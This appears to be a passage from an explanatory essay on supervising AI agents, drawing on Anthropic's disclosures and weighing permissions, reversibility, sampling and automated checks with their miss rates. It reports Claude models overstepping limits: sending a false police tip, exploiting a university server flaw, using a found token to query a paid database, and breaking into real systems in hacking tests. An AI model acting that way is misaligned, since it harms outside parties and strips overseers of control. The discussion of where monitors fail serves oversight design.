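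Anthropic had an automated process that could act on real websites, and for ten weeks nobody noticed what it had done there. The model did nothing to hide the tip, and a person who read it would probably have seen at once that it should not go to the police. So the delay doesn't show that overseers lack skill or that a tired reviewer made a mistake.

The tip was one of several such cases that Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Some involved websites of US government agencies. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis, so it used a flaw in another program on the university's server to run commands there. In a third, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database behind it without paying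 the usual fee. Anthropic calls most of these cases "persistence" because the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company judged that they had "minimal real-world impact".

Such actions can be hard to notice afterwards because there are so many records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns more serious cases, in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests that were supposed to have no internet access. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had overlooked another set, which was discovered in August while it was gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

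Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Reviewing all 481 million at one minute each would take one person about 4,000 years of full-time work, so people can't do this kind of review without software. AISI's December 2026 report on frontier models, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, suggests that such reviews may become harder for software too.

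### Oversight without constant attention

After discovering the false tip, Anthropic shut down the process that had sent it and added a validation step for future tests. It later turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. An agent without internet access can't send a form to the police, even if no one is monitoring it.

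With limited permissions, somebody decides once, in advance and without hurrying, what the agent may reach. The agent can then do less, and Anthropic says that isolating agents in this way takes continual maintenance because each new ability needs its own settings. A list of forbidden actions is weaker than a list of allowed ones. Anthropic's instructions to the model listed forbidden actions but left out submitting a form. If the test had allowed only reading pages and clicking links, the model would have needed permission to submit the form.

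Reversible actions need less supervision because a person can correct them later. Anthropic could not have taken back the tip once the police had it, but programmers normally keep earlier versions of their files and can restore them. Claude Code's automated mode therefore lets the agent edit files inside a project without any check. Someone still has to notice a mistake, but noticing it the next day may be soon enough.

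The value of delaying an irreversible action depends on what happens if nobody intervenes. If Anthropic had held outgoing forms for an hour and then sent them automatically, the tip would have reached the police early on Sunday morning, probably before anyone had looked at it. If it had held them until someone approved them, the tip would have waited until at least Monday. But with hundreds of forms in the queue, reviewers would go back to approving everything, so delays suit actions that are both rare and irreversible.

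As with discarded alerts, reading a random sample of an agent's actions rarely catches an isolated error but can reveal one that the agent makes repeatedly. Someone who reads 100 of the 10,000 requests in the earlier example has about a 10% chance of seeing any of the ten harmful ones. But if one test run in 100 ended with a form sent to a real organisation, a sample of 300 runs would have a 95% chance of including at least one such run. Anthropic has not published how often this happened in its test, but a weekly sample might have exposed the gap in the instructions well before September.

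#### Automated checks with a human appeal

An automated check can apply the same scrutiny to every request, so that a person decides only the disputed cases. In Claude Code, such a check blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed at outside systems, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software asks the user how to proceed.

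In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The tests included only 52 such real cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The table applies these figures and the earlier ones to the ten harmful requests.

| Who reviews the requests | Harmful requests missed, on average | Chance of missing at least one |
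|---|---|---|
| A person who catches 95% | 0.5 | 40% |
| The automated check, at its rate for planted commands (89%) | 1.1 | 69% |
| The automated check, at its rate for real cases (83%) | 1.7 | 84% |
| A person who catches 60% | 4 | 99.4% |
| A person who catches 13.6%, like the testers | 8.6 | Practically 100% |

The check does much better than the testers did but worse than a person who actually reads every request, and Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves. The check also leaves people far less to read. If it wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless requests, it would block about 40 of the 9,990 harmless requests and about eight of the ten harmful ones. A person who heard an appeal against every block would have about 48 cases to decide, which would take 48 minutes at a minute each. About one in six of those cases would be harmful, compared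 with one in 1,000 of all requests.

A person hearing an appeal could still make things worse by approving a harmful action that the check had rightly blocked. The agent may offer a persuasive reason for it. Anthropic's check reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into a wrong decision. The person could likewise compare the action with the original request before reading the agent's reasons.

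Combining these designs does more than perfecting any one of them. Suppose that limited permissions make six of the ten harmful actions impossible and that people can easily undo another two. That leaves two that could do lasting damage, and a check that catches 83% of harmful actions has a 31% chance of missing at least one of them. The reviewer who reads all 10,000 requests and catches 95% of the harmful ones has a 40% chance of missing at least one of the original ten.

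Appeals never reveal the harmful actions that the check allowed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. The company tried rewording the check's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. Such an error is likely to recur wherever the same check runs, as KataGo's did, so people should draw some of their random samples from the actions it allowed.
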